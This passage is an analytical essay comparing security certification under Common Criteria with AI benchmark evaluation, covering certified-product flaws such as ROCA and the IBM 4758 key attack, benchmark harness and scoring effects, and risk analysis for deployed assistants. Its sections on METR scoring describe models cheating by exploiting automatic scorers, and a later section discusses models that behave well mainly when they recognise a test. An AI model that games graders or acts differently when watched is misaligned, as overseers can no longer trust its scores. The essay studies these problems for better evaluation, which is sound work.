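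Meanwhile, banks told customers who disputed withdrawals that they must have been careless or complicit, because someone had used their PIN. Without the report, these customers couldn't show a court what the laboratory had or hadn't tested.

The case is good evidence that a laboratory can pass a product that plainly fails a requirement on the list. It is weaker evidence about Common Criteria itself, because APACS left out the government review and the published report, the two steps meant to hold laboratories accountable. It's impossible to know whether a reviewer would have noticed the flaw.

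### Nine classes of failure

A laboratory might be lenient for economic reasons, but honest people can also produce a weak evaluation. Patel sorts the recurring problems in the evaluation itself into nine classes, from the drafting of the Security Target to the years after certification.

Five of the classes have less to do with box-ticking. A manufacturer may commit to a profile that its product can't meet, for instance because the profile requires local log storage and the device has none. The product may not do what the Security Target claims. The documents and test records may be too poor to support a verdict. The manufacturer may depend on cryptographic parts from suppliers who won't explain how they work. An administrator who follows the instructions may not end up with the configuration that the laboratory examined. The other four classes are more relevant because in each of them a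 product can meet every requirement and still give buyers less than they would expect from the certificate.

Patel's evidence has limits, most of which he states himself. He draws on his experience as an evaluator at one American laboratory between 2019 and 2021, supplemented by public documents. His study is qualitative, so it can't show how often each failure occurs. He also had less hands-on experience with vulnerability analysis than with any other class.

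### Boundaries that leave out what matters

A manufacturer can scope the evaluation so narrowly that it excludes the parts customers rely on, or leave security functions to other systems. Each omission may be reasonable, but Patel points out that enough of them "hollow the evaluation out". He blames commercial pressure and consultants who look for the smallest claim that a laboratory can evaluate.

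In *sec-certs*, a large study of public certification records, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) found a network camera whose certification report assumed that attackers could not connect a malicious device to the local network. The evaluators therefore probably never tested the camera's network interface. Anderson and Fuloria mention a certificate for Windows NT that covered only workstations without disks, a setup that few customers would have wanted.

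The IBM 4758, a module that banks used to protect cryptographic keys, shows how damaging it can be to limit what an evaluation covers. It was the first product to reach the highest level of FIPS 140, an American scheme, similar to Common Criteria, for evaluating cryptographic equipment. Evaluators had examined its hardware, which could detect drilling, temperature changes and X-rays, but not the IBM software that controlled what a user could do with the keys.

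Murdoch and colleagues describe how to steal the keys without touching the hardware. The software exported strong 112-bit keys only if they were encrypted under another 112-bit key. It also let users create weak 56-bit keys, which an attacker could work out by trying every possibility (this took two days in 2001). A 112-bit key consists of two 56-bit halves, and the software didn't check that the halves belonged together. An attacker could create two weak keys, work out both and join them into one key that the module accepted as strong. The attacker could then export the bank's other keys under it and decrypt them all. According to Anderson and Fuloria, most customers hadn't realised that the certificate covered only the hardware.

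Government reviewers sometimes object to a boundary. Patel cites a published Security Target whose revision history shows the manufacturer expanding the boundary in response to the certifier's comments. A shared profile that sets the boundary also helps.

### Testing where testing is easy

A profile prescribes a test for every requirement, but some requirements get much more thorough testing than others. When a router accepts a connection, the evaluator controls the machine at the other end and can try one variation after another. When the router starts the connection, the evaluator depends on whatever commands the router offers. Patel recalls that evaluators sometimes had to copy their tools onto the device and run them there. The role that is harder to test tends to get less coverage, but the certificate doesn't record the difference.

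Other requirements concern what a device does when something breaks. For example, it may have to shut down if its random number generator fails. The laboratory often can't cause such a failure from outside, so the manufacturer supplies a modified version that can fail on command. The laboratory then tests a device slightly different from the product on sale.

Even a correct refusal can be hard to verify. If an evaluator enters a wrong password over an encrypted connection, the recording shows that the device closed the connection, but not why.

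The prescribed tests also check each requirement separately. A device might properly check whether another machine's credentials have been revoked, and let machines quickly resume earlier sessions, but skip the revocation check when a session resumes. No test on the list covers this combination. Adding combinations would soon make the list unmanageable, because a device with 40 settings needs 40 individual tests but has 780 pairs of settings.

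### A search limited by time and public sources

In an evaluation against a profile, vulnerability analysis starts from publicly known weaknesses, though buyers may imagine weeks of attacks by experts. The evaluator can't look up a weakness that someone publishes a month later, or check the history of a software library without knowing that the product contains it.

Patel points out that commercial pressure can affect this step, because evaluators have no script for finding unknown flaws. A lenient laboratory can stop looking early and still follow the rules.

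More testing time would be of limited help. Anderson imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which shows up on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 10,000 hours will find about ten bugs. A defender who tests for 100 million hours will find about 100,000, a tenth of the total. The defender therefore has only a 10% chance of having found any given bug the attacker found, and about a one in ten billion chance of having found all ten. The calculation assumes that bugs are independent, whereas real bugs often share a cause, so a single fix can remove many of them. But no laboratory has anything like 100 million hours to spend testing a router.

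### Certificates that stay fixed while products change

Changes to a device's settings, like security patches, can mean it no longer matches what was certified. An administrator may enable an old encryption method for one outdated machine, or change a setting to trace a fault and forget to change it back. Patel points out that nothing alerts the owner when a device leaves its evaluated configuration, and that nobody has the job of watching for it.

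A maintenance update extends a product's certificate to cover minor changes. Janovsky and colleagues looked for products with a vulnerability that became public between certification and such an update, and read the 25 updates they found. One manufacturer had left a vulnerable feature in the product and revised the instructions to keep it switched off. Another took three years after certification to fix three vulnerabilities that had been public before the product was certified. Several argued that a vulnerability lay outside the evaluation boundary, but gave their reasons in a report that the public can't read.

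Certification schemes don't seem to end certificates early because of known flaws. The researchers found 43 certificates that were valid for less than a year, which suggests they were withdrawn, but only two belonged to products with a recorded vulnerability.

### What the certificate record shows

If certification works, products that have undergone more scrutiny should have fewer or less serious flaws. To test this, Janovsky and colleagues wrote software that downloaded the public documents for 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates. The software then matched the names of certified products with entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. When the researchers checked a sample of 100 certificates by hand, 89% of the matches were correct.

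About 7% of the products (362) had at least one recorded vulnerability. This is a minimum, because many flaws never reach the database and some product names don't match those in the database. About 41% of the vulnerabilities were public before the certification date. The manufacturers may have patched them before the evaluation, but the public documents often don't show whether they did.

The researchers then compared the graded requirements with the number and average severity of vulnerabilities that became public while a certificate was valid. They used rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A value near zero means no consistent relationship, and a negative value means products with stricter requirements tended to have fewer or milder flaws. They left out smartcards, whose makers rarely report flaws to the database.

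| What the grade measures | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level (EAL) | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.33 |
| Handling of reported flaws | 0.06 | 0.14 |

A higher assurance level was therefore associated with practically the same number of known vulnerabilities, but somewhat less severe ones. Janovsky and colleagues call the relationship with severity strong, which seems generous, since a correlation of −0.28 accounts for only about 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in the rankings. It's still the best evidence in the study that stricter evaluation does some good.

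The last row shows a positive correlation instead. The researchers tested only for negative correlations, so they didn't examine it further. One possible explanation is that companies with good procedures for handling flaws also publish more of them. If so, a count of recorded vulnerabilities partly measures a manufacturer's openness.

Products evaluated at higher levels may also be simpler, or of kinds that researchers seldom examine, which could affect the results. The study also counts a flaw against a certified product even if the flaw lies outside the evaluation boundary. This matches what most buyers would expect a certificate to cover, but it makes the figures a poor measure of how well laboratories did the work they were asked to do.

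### ROCA, TPM-Fail and Minerva

ROCA, one of the best-known flaws in certified products, affected chips that store cryptographic keys. Such a chip has a public key, which anyone may see, and a private key, which must stay secret. The chipmaker Infineon generated these pairs with a software library whose keys followed a pattern, which let an attacker calculate the private key from the public one. Researchers outside the certification process discovered the flaw in chips certified at high assurance levels, for which evaluators had assumed highly capable attackers.

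Estonia's electronic identity cards used the library. In June 2017 an Austrian provider warned EU members about two other certified products that contained it. Janovsky and colleagues report that the warning named a company that had built Infineon's chip into its own product, not Infineon itself. They also report that the Estonian government learned of the danger to its cards only in early September, close to local elections with electronic voting. The researchers' software later linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found another 119 that referred to them. Not all of the products covered by these certificates were necessarily vulnerable, but a manufacturer that builds on a certified component may inherit its flaws.

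TPM-Fail and Minerva both exploited small differences in the time a chip takes to sign a message. An attacker who measures enough signatures can work out the private key. TPM-Fail affected a certified chip used to protect keys in computers. Minerva affected, among other products, a certified smartcard that used a separately certified cryptographic toolkit. The toolkit had secure functions and faster ones that weren't protected against timing measurements, and its Security Target described the difference. The card's developers had probably used the fast ones by mistake. Evaluators had examined both the card and the toolkit, but the flaw came from how the card used the toolkit.

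### Whether uncertified products would have done worse

Flaws in certified products don't show that certification has no effect. Showing that would require comparing certified products with similar uncertified ones. If 7% of certified firewalls have a known flaw, the certificate looks valuable when 15% of comparable uncertified firewalls have one, and worthless when the figure is also 7%.

Janovsky and colleagues had no such comparison group. They came closest when they compared types of flaw and found that certified products and open-source projects had much the same ones, with memory errors and poor input checking near the top. But two groups can have the same mix of flaws and very different numbers of them. Comparing the numbers could also mislead, because governments and banks buy many of the certified products, so attackers and researchers probably study those products more closely.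 Larger companies may also be more likely to seek certificates, and their products might differ from others even without certification.

Lists of vulnerabilities also leave out the flaws that manufacturers fix before or during an evaluation. Patel, although a critic, makes much of the case for certification. Prescribed tests catch devices that accept an outdated protocol they claim to reject, or that trust a chain of digital certificates the evaluator has deliberately broken. If the manufacturer provides an honest list of components, the vulnerability search reliably catches flaws inherited from old software libraries. Ordinary buyers couldn't do this work themselves. Because the tests are public, manufacturers can also run them and correct mistakes before the laboratory sees them.

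Still, a manufacturer whose product fails a test may delete the relevant claim from the Security Target instead of improving the product. The buyer then gets a more accurate document but the same device, unless the profile makes the feature mandatory.

According to Anderson, the British government had supported Common Criteria for years but concluded by 2017 that the criteria were neither necessary nor sufficient for security. It stopped issuing certificates in 2019. Anderson acknowledges that the scheme has had limited success in specialised markets such as smartcards and hardware for storing keys. Both judgements fit the evidence, because a test can remove common mistakes without making a product safe from a determined attacker.

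### Faults that better practice could cure

Patel attributes seven of his nine classes to decisions a product team controls. Before signing a contract, a team can compare its product with the profile line by line, which he estimates would take one engineer a week. Someone who didn't write the instructions can try them on a new device. Designers can add a command that tells administrators whether the device is still in its evaluated configuration.

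This doesn't mean that seven-ninths of failures are curable. Patel has no data on how often each problem occurs, and he favoured curable problems by including only those a product team could have prevented. He also says little about whether a team would want to prevent them. A manufacturer has good reason to improve bad instructions, which delay the evaluation and cost it money, but it may prefer to keep a narrow boundary, which saves money. A common profile or a strict reviewer is a better remedy for a narrow boundary than advice to product teams. Manufacturers also can't do much about untested combinations of settings, which result from the way the list is written.

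The remaining two classes of problem, the limited search for vulnerabilities and the fixed certificate, are inherent in the certification model. A list of components makes the search more useful, but evaluators still have to stop at some point. Although a status command makes changes visible, the certificate still refers to one version.

Reforming the institutions could reduce the conflict of interest. Murdoch and colleagues suggest that manufacturers should perhaps not be free to choose the laboratory when other people depend on the result, and that advances in criminals' methods should trigger a new evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues want laboratories to publish enough about their tests for others to repeat them. Reviewers could also be paid for what they find, as in a NASA programme Anderson describes, where contractors checked the software for crewed space flights and earned a bonus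 for every bug. Each of these measures would give evaluators more reason to look hard, but would also cause delays. Evaluators under the Orange Book had the right incentives, but vendors waited years for them.

None of the reforms would help much with a product that changes every week. By the time a laboratory finishes testing, customers are using a later version, and with a cloud service they can't stay on the old one. Patel considers having schemes either certify the process that produces each version and test occasional samples, or certify a small, stable core and let the rest change. The first would give buyers less assurance about the version they are using, and the second would leave more of the product uncertified. He thinks neither is ready for use and expects machine-learning components to make the problem harder.

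## What fixed test lists measure, and miss, in AI models

Patel expects machine learning to make certification harder because Common Criteria depends on behaviour that someone can list. A router, for example, has few enough encryption methods for an evaluator to try them all.

Nobody can write such a list for a machine-learning component. Its behaviour depends on numerical weights, often billions of them, that the developer adjusts during training, and people discover its typical failures by using or attacking it. Patel mentions two kinds, adversarial inputs and distribution shift. An attacker designs an adversarial input to make the model go wrong. Distribution shift occurs when the model receives data unlike its training data, as the electricity supplier's assistant might if a storm brought thousands of messages of a kind that was rare in that data.

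A fixed test of a model is therefore a sample. The imaginary standard for customer-service assistants contains 500 harmful requests, but people can phrase a harmful request in any number of ways. Jamison (2026) explains in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* that NIST AI 800-3, a publication on statistics, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is the model's performance on the fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, which is an estimate for the wider population of similar questions. The two can differ, and evaluators have to calculate them differently. Even a good estimate of generalized accuracy covers only similar questions, so it can't show how the model handles a kind of request that nobody thought to include.

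The product's version also changes whenever the developer changes the weights. With ordinary software, an engineer can often show that a patch to the display code doesn't affect the encryption. It is much harder to show that training an assistant to be politer hasn't changed how it responds to a fraudster. Patel leaves open what a security requirement for a classifier should claim and how a prescribed test could check it. He reasons from the structure of Common Criteria and has no results from AI products, but the structural point is hard to dispute.

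It applies to the model, but an AI system also contains a good deal of ordinary software. A standard can still list who may log in, which tools the model can use, which actions the system records and how long it keeps those records. For the electricity supplier, a list could require the software to reject any change of bank account made without a code sent to the customer's phone. The evaluator would try the change with no code, an expired code and another customer's code. If the software rejects all three attempts, the protection doesn't depend on what the model writes.

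Patel's rule for testing routers that a refusal counts only if it happens for the right reason helps to distinguish the model from its surroundings, though he doesn't make that distinction himself. When a bank account stays the same during a test, the evaluator has tested an access control if the software blocked the change, but if the model declined to try, the evaluator has one observation of a model that may behave differently in the next conversation.

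### One model, several scores

Evaluators can get very different results from the same benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The difference came from the test harness, meaning the software, tools and settings through which a model runs during a test. The foundation got the lower score with its Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. It got the higher score with a harness that included features OpenAI had designed for managing context, the information available to a model as it works. The foundation treats 62.7% as the score to compare with other companies' models, while OpenAI announced that its model "saturates" the benchmark.

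The lower score is useful for comparing Astra with its rivals under common conditions, and the higher one is useful because it may be closer to what a customer can achieve with OpenAI's own tools. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with a rival's score on the Standard harness would be the same mistake as comparing two Common Criteria certificates without checking what each evaluation boundary includes.

Scoring rules can matter even more. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled human would need. In June 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 11.3 hours, about 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating.

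A model cheats if, for example, it exploits a flaw in the automatic scorer instead of doing the task. An evaluator can count that attempt as a failure because the model didn't do the work, count it as a success because the scorer accepted it, or leave it out. Counting it as a failure lowers the model's horizon, and counting it as a success raises it. The highest horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behavior was the same in each case.

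If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would require them under two of the scoring rules but not under the third. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, which applies to the two larger figures. None of the three numbers measures how often the model cheated, which may be the most important thing to know before giving it access to a company's computers.

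### What has to be the same

For scores to be comparable, a standard has to fix the harness, the elicitation effort and the scoring.

The harness includes the tools a model can use, the instructions it receives, and the time and number of attempts it gets. The choice of whether to allow internet access is especially important, because a model with a search engine may look up the answers. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that NIST singled out internet access in its draft guidance on benchmarks.

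Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to get a model to show the most it can do. If one laboratory tries three prompts and another tries 300, the difference between their scores partly reflects this difference in effort. Many models can also use more computation to reason before they answer, which tends to raise both the score and the cost. A standard therefore needs to set common limits on staff time, attempts and computing, or at least require evaluators to report how much of each they used.

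Scoring includes how to treat partial answers, refusals and cheating, and who or what does the grading. Many evaluators use another language model as the judge, and replacing the judge can change the scores. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) recommend keeping the exact scoring rules, the judge's version and the instructions to the model. They find a name such as "GPT-4" too vague to identify which model someone tested. Evaluators should also record the date of access, the settings and, where they can, a checksum of the weights (a short code that changes if the file does).

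Using a common harness or prompt makes results easier to reproduce, but it can also make a model look less capable than it is. That error is serious when the test measures whether a model can help with a biological weapon, because a determined user will not stick to the standard settings. Evaluators can address this by publishing two results, as the ARC Prize Foundation did. They can use a common harness to compare models and a separate best effort to find out what each model can do.

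### Risks that the common benchmarks leave out

A comparable score is of little use if the test omits the risk in question. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked how well popular benchmarks cover the risks named in the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act. They took 13 capabilities from the code, such as offensive hacking, and nine propensities (behavioural tendencies), such as discrimination.

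The researchers chose five benchmarks from those that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google mentioned in their public documents, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of difficult questions written by experts. They left out tests of pure coding or mathematics. The six benchmarks contained 194,955 questions, 59% of them from MMLU, a collection of academic and professional exam questions. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled every question with the capabilities and propensities it tested. A question could receive several labels or none.

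| Capability or propensity in the EU code | Questions with this label |
|---|---|
| Hallucination (presenting false information as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
| Offensive hacking | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 |
| Resisting control or seeking power | 15 |
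| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

Prandi and colleagues also grouped the labels under the code's four systemic risks. They put coverage at 88.2% for harmful manipulation, 1.7% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, 0.8% for hacking and 0.4% for loss of control. The code doesn't specify which capabilities and propensities belong to which risk, so the researchers used their own judgement.

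Even the well-covered areas are tested less thoroughly than it first appears. Most of the 88.2% for manipulation comes from questions about hallucination and bias, and because the researchers added up labels, they may have counted some questions twice. The hallucination label includes tens of thousands of ordinary exam questions from MMLU, on the reasoning that a wrong answer is a false statement. But failing to recall a date is a different problem from inventing a court case. Most of the roughly 800 questions about misalignment with human values test knowledge of ethical theories, which reveals little about how a model will act.

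Experts annotated a sample of 597 questions to check the labels. Gemini's agreement with them, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. These are good results overall, since kappa is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, but they provide very little evidence about the rarest labels. If 17 questions in 194,955 concern weapons of mass destruction, a random sample of 597 would contain about 0.05 of them on average, so the experts had almost no chance to check whether Gemini labels such questions correctly.

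Gemini's labels for Humanity's Last Exam also look odd. It labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, 1,852 as tests of hallucination, and 1,855 as tests of unreliable performance. It probably gave the same set of labels to mostly the same questions. These doubtful labels account for more than half of the reported coverage of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

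The broad finding holds despite these problems. Even if Gemini had missed nine out of ten questions about hacking, the true number would be about 310, or 0.16% of the total. But the study can't show that developers fail to test for these risks at all, because Prandi and colleagues examined only six public benchmarks. They acknowledge that companies also commission specialised tests, which are often confidential.

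Newer benchmarks fill some of the gaps. DualChem, a 600-question chemistry benchmark from Scale AI and CAISSI, is about 35 times as large as the set of 17 questions. According to FedScoop, Scale tested roughly 30 models on it, which generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored around 67%. The models often identified a question's potential for harmful use and answered anyway. Scale's researchers found that, contrary to their expectations, models did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low. A standard built from the most popular benchmarks of 2025 would have missed this behaviour.

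### A checklist for benchmarks

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found weaknesses in how they measure safety. 170 tested only for failures that researchers already understood, such as responses to a fixed set of known attacks. Another 33 tested for new forms of known problems, and just two tested for failures that nobody had anticipated. The focus on known failures is partly a matter of definition, since people who write fixed questions must have something in mind to test. But the developers of only 72 benchmarks stated which risks they left out.

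The main result in 166 benchmarks was a pass or failure rate. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. In 143, the model answered a single message, so these benchmarks couldn't test whether a fraudster could win the model's trust over ten messages. One researcher classified the benchmarks and a second reviewed the results, and the authors regard the exact counts as indicative.

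A pass rate also doesn't reflect how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests a model fails to refuse by the share of real conversations that contain such requests. On the benchmark AIR 2024, for example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 80.6% of requests for sexual content and 84.8% of those involving violence or extremism. In WildChat, a large collection of real conversations, sexual content made up 5.93% of queries and violence or extremism 0.79%.

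- Sexual content: (1 − 0.806) × 0.0593 ≈ 0.0115, or about 11.5 failures per 1,000 queries.
- Violence or extremism: (1 − 0.848) × 0.0079 ≈ 0.0012, or about 1.2 failures per 1,000 queries.

The refusal rates are close, but the estimated exposure differs almost tenfold. The estimate assumes that users of this model behave like the people in WildChat and that their requests are as hard to refuse as the benchmark's. It also counts a crude story and instructions for an attack as one failure each.

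Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark of mental-health advice for American teenagers, and added estimates of severity and of how many teenagers use each product. For suicide attempts resulting in injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. The estimated potential harm was still about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The inputs are rough, but the comparison shows why two models with equal scores may call for different decisions.

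The review's recommendations come with a 37-item checklist for benchmark designers. The items include defining each harm, stating whose values decide what counts as harmful, reporting confidence intervals, checking the model's training data for test questions, and recording the version of every component.

Yu and colleagues applied the checklist to AIR 2024, which takes its risk categories from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. A model gets 1 point for refusing a harmful request, 0.5 for an ambiguous response and 0 for complying, and its refusal rate is the share of responses that earn the full point. AIR 2024 fully met seven of the checklist's 37 items, partly met 15 and failed 15.

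The benchmark's documentation explains its coverage well. Its designers compared it with three earlier benchmarks and found that the most comprehensive of them covered only 71% of the new benchmark's detailed risk categories. They also checked the automatic judge, GPT-4o, against human judges, with a kappa of 0.86. But they reported refusal rates without confidence intervals, didn't check for leaked questions and tested only single messages. They also didn't fully record the judge's settings, so another team might not get the same scores.

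Here a checklist exposes weak measurement because its items concern the benchmark's design and documentation. Two readers should agree, for example, on whether a report includes a confidence interval. The total of seven out of 37 is less informative, since it gives a one-sentence disclaimer the same weight as a search for leaked questions. Yu and colleagues also wrote the list, applied it themselves and published the result for only one benchmark. A designer could satisfy many of the items with careful wording and still ask poor questions.

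### Training for the test and recognising it

A manufacturer that adjusts its router until it passes the public SSH test has corrected the router's SSH settings, because the test covers all the permitted options. But a developer that trains a model on a test's 500 harmful requests may fix little beyond those requests. The model's score rises even if the model hasn't become safer in general, so an evaluator can't tell from the score alone whether it has.

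Developers can train a model on test questions without meaning to, because they use enormous amounts of internet text, which can include benchmark questions. Prandi and colleagues cite research in which many leading models appeared to have memorised questions from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. OpenAI had deliberately included data from both in GPT-4's training to improve its reasoning. This was a reasonable way to teach mathematics, but it made the benchmarks a poor test of how well GPT-4 could solve new problems.

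Evaluators can keep their questions secret, as Scale AI does. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models submitted by developers on sequestered data with common scoring, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. Specialists supply the data, and no one may use it for training. The first tasks are in quantum science, genomics and public safety. However, outsiders can't check secret questions for mistakes, and developers can't use them to find faults in their models early. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, an evaluator also has to send the secret questions there.

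Keeping test questions secret doesn't help if a model can recognise that it is being tested. Test questions often have telltale features, such as a tidy format, an implausibly convenient scenario or a request more openly harmful than most real ones. Prandi and colleagues worry that training can teach models to refuse in obvious test situations while leaving harmful tendencies that subtler prompts bring out. This can happen without anyone intending it. If training rewards good behaviour mainly in situations that look like tests, the model may learn to behave well mainly in those situations.

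An assistant can pass a test it would otherwise fail if it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose it recognises 80% of the harmful requests in a test as test items and refuses all of them, but refuses only 90% of the rest. Its score is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98, which meets the imaginary standard's 98% requirement. In ordinary use, where nothing looks like a test, it would refuse only 90% of harmful requests. More questions of the same kind would make the 98% estimate more precise but no closer to 90%. Evaluators have to make their tests resemble real use, or compare the results with what happens after release.

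### What NIST and the international network recommend

In January 2026, NIST released AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests of language models. According to Smith's summary, NIST thinks benchmarks suit tasks that are structured, have verifiable answers and stay stable over time. They are less effective when the judgement is subjective, the situation keeps changing or people take part in the task. By this standard, a benchmark could properly test whether the supplier's assistant reads a bill correctly, but it would be a poor way to decide whether the assistant pressed a customer in debt into an unsuitable payment plan.

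NIST wants evaluators to first write down what they are trying to measure and how they will use the result, then record whether each benchmark measures that directly or only measures something related. During testing, they should keep conditions comparable across models, control costs and prevent cheating. They should report uncertainty and avoid claims that go beyond what they tested. These recommendations are mostly procedural and leave evaluators to decide which risks matter.

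AI 800-2 doesn't appear to be final, so a standard that cited it now would be citing a draft, although other institutes already build on it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* called AI 800-2 an initial public draft and invited comments until 31 March 2026. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers told NIST about their work on the reliability of AI agents. NIST doesn't seem to have published a final version by late November, when it asked for comments on a separate draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

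The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) is one group that builds on it. The network has ten members, including the UK, the US, Japan and the European Union, and completed its first guidance on good practice in July 2026. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), presents this guidance as a complement to AI 800-2 with more advice for outside evaluators, particularly on elicitation.

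The guidance in NAAIMES (2026) excludes red-teaming, the interpretation of results and tests of AI agents, though many of its practices also apply to agents. Testing agents requires further decisions about the software around the model, the isolated environment in which it runs and how consistently it performs. The members have therefore agreed most fully so far on the tests that are easiest to standardise, and they plan to address agents next.

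AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out broader principles. Evaluators should set clear objectives, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and check transcripts for faults. They should choose between measuring a model's best performance and its performance in expected use, because the two require different settings. They should also consider other languages and cultures, since a safeguard that works in English may fail elsewhere.

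The members haven't agreed on several matters that a common standard would need to settle, including how flexible report templates should be. They also have no established practice for testing whole systems as opposed to models. Singapore's institute has since proposed starting a system test by identifying the relevant risks and then building a realistic environment and data set. Canada's institute favours publishing as much as possible about an evaluation but withholding dangerous data and details of successful attacks. France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to ask first which decision the test will inform and what result would change it.

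Another open question is whether evaluations should use risk models, which explain how what an evaluator measures could lead to harm. AISI reports that some outside evaluators already use them, and that at their best they tie a test to a concrete scenario. Participants in the network's discussions also pointed out that some evaluations, such as running a model on a public benchmark, aren't meant to measure risk.

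## How risk analysis decides what to test and what result is acceptable

A score of 98% is not enough to decide whether to release an AI model. The decision also depends on who would be harmed by the failures in the other 2%, how often and how badly. Some evaluators already use risk models to work this out, and engineers have long analysed the risks of aircraft and power stations in a similar way. Much of the engineers' method also works for AI, but most of their ways of estimating probability don't.

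### From the intended use to the hazards

A risk analysis starts with a description of who will use the system, where and for what. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) calls this the operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a car is designed to work. If a car is designed for motorways in clear weather, nobody should assume that it is safe in a city or in snow. General-purpose language models usually come without such limits, and Khlaaf thinks this makes their risks impossible to assess as a whole. She wants a separate assessment for each intended use of a model, just as aviation authorities certify a particular design of aircraft rather than vehicles in general.

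Khlaaf describes the operating conditions under five headings: the field of application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as age or disability, and the assets at stake. Assessors ask what could go wrong in each combination of these. One of her examples combines human health, training data and race. A program that recognises skin cancer may classify a cancer as a harmless mark if it was trained on too few pictures of darker skin.

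The imaginary electricity supplier could describe its assistant in the same way. The assistant chats in English with household customers who have logged in to their accounts, and it isn't supposed to handle emergencies. The heading "disability" gives assessors a reason to think of a customer on a ventilator, who may report a power cut to the assistant anyway. The heading "assets" gives them a reason to think of refunds that a fraudster could redirect. The headings make assessors more likely to think of these cases, but don't guarantee it.

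Each of these conditions is a hazard, meaning something that can lead to harm. A risk is a hazard combined with its likelihood and severity. Assessors look for hazards even in a system that works exactly as its developer intended, and Khlaaf criticises AI researchers who treat safety as making systems follow human intentions. For example, a self-driving car must move into the correct lane before a turn, which is a functional requirement, but it also must not force other drivers to brake or swerve hard as it does so, which is a separate safety requirement. Similarly, an assistant that collects debts just as the supplier wished could still leave a customer without money for food.

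This search is wider than the one behind a Protection Profile, in which ND iTC lists the ways attackers could harm a router or its traffic. Khlaaf defines security as protecting a system from its surroundings, and safety as protecting the surroundings from the system. The refund fraud concerns both. But assessors who looked only for attackers would miss the fault in the skin cancer program, because nobody is attacking it.

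### From a hazard to a test

Assessors next trace the steps by which a hazard could lead to harm. For a redirected refund, the supplier might identify the following path. All the figures are invented.

| Step on the path to harm | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A fraudster with a stolen password asks for refunds to go to a new account | 3,000 times a year | Records of fraud by telephone |
| The assistant agrees | 1% to 20% of attempts | A guess |
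| The supplier pays out a refund before anyone notices | 50% of changes | Past cases |

Multiplying the three estimates gives between 15 and 300 stolen refunds a year. All of the uncertainty comes from the second step, because nobody knows how easily a fraudster can persuade the assistant, so a test is most useful there. Asking the assistant 300 general questions about electricity would not help estimate any of the steps.

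The supplier also needs a threshold. Suppose its telephone staff lose about ten refunds a year to fraudsters, and it decides that the assistant must not lose more. Since half of the wrongful changes lead to a payment, the assistant can make at most 20 wrongful changes in 3,000 attempts, a failure rate of about 0.67%. The imaginary checklist, with its 98% refusal rate, would have allowed a failure rate of 2%, or 30 stolen refunds. A smaller supplier that faced 300 attempts a year could accept a failure rate of 6.7% and still lose no more than ten refunds. The acceptable result depends on where the product is used, so a standard can't set one threshold for every product.

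When assessors lack figures like these, they can sort hazards into a grid. Khlaaf adapts one from MIL-STD-882E, a US military standard, with four grades of severity from "minor" to "catastrophic" and five of frequency from "improbable" to "frequent". She places the skin cancer hazard at "critical" and "probable". A grid helps a team decide which hazards to deal with first, but its categories are broad. In one of her examples, "occasional" ranges from one in 1,000 to one in ten, so the supplier couldn't use it to check a limit of 0.67%. Somebody would also still have to decide which cells of the grid are acceptable.

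### What a test without failures can show

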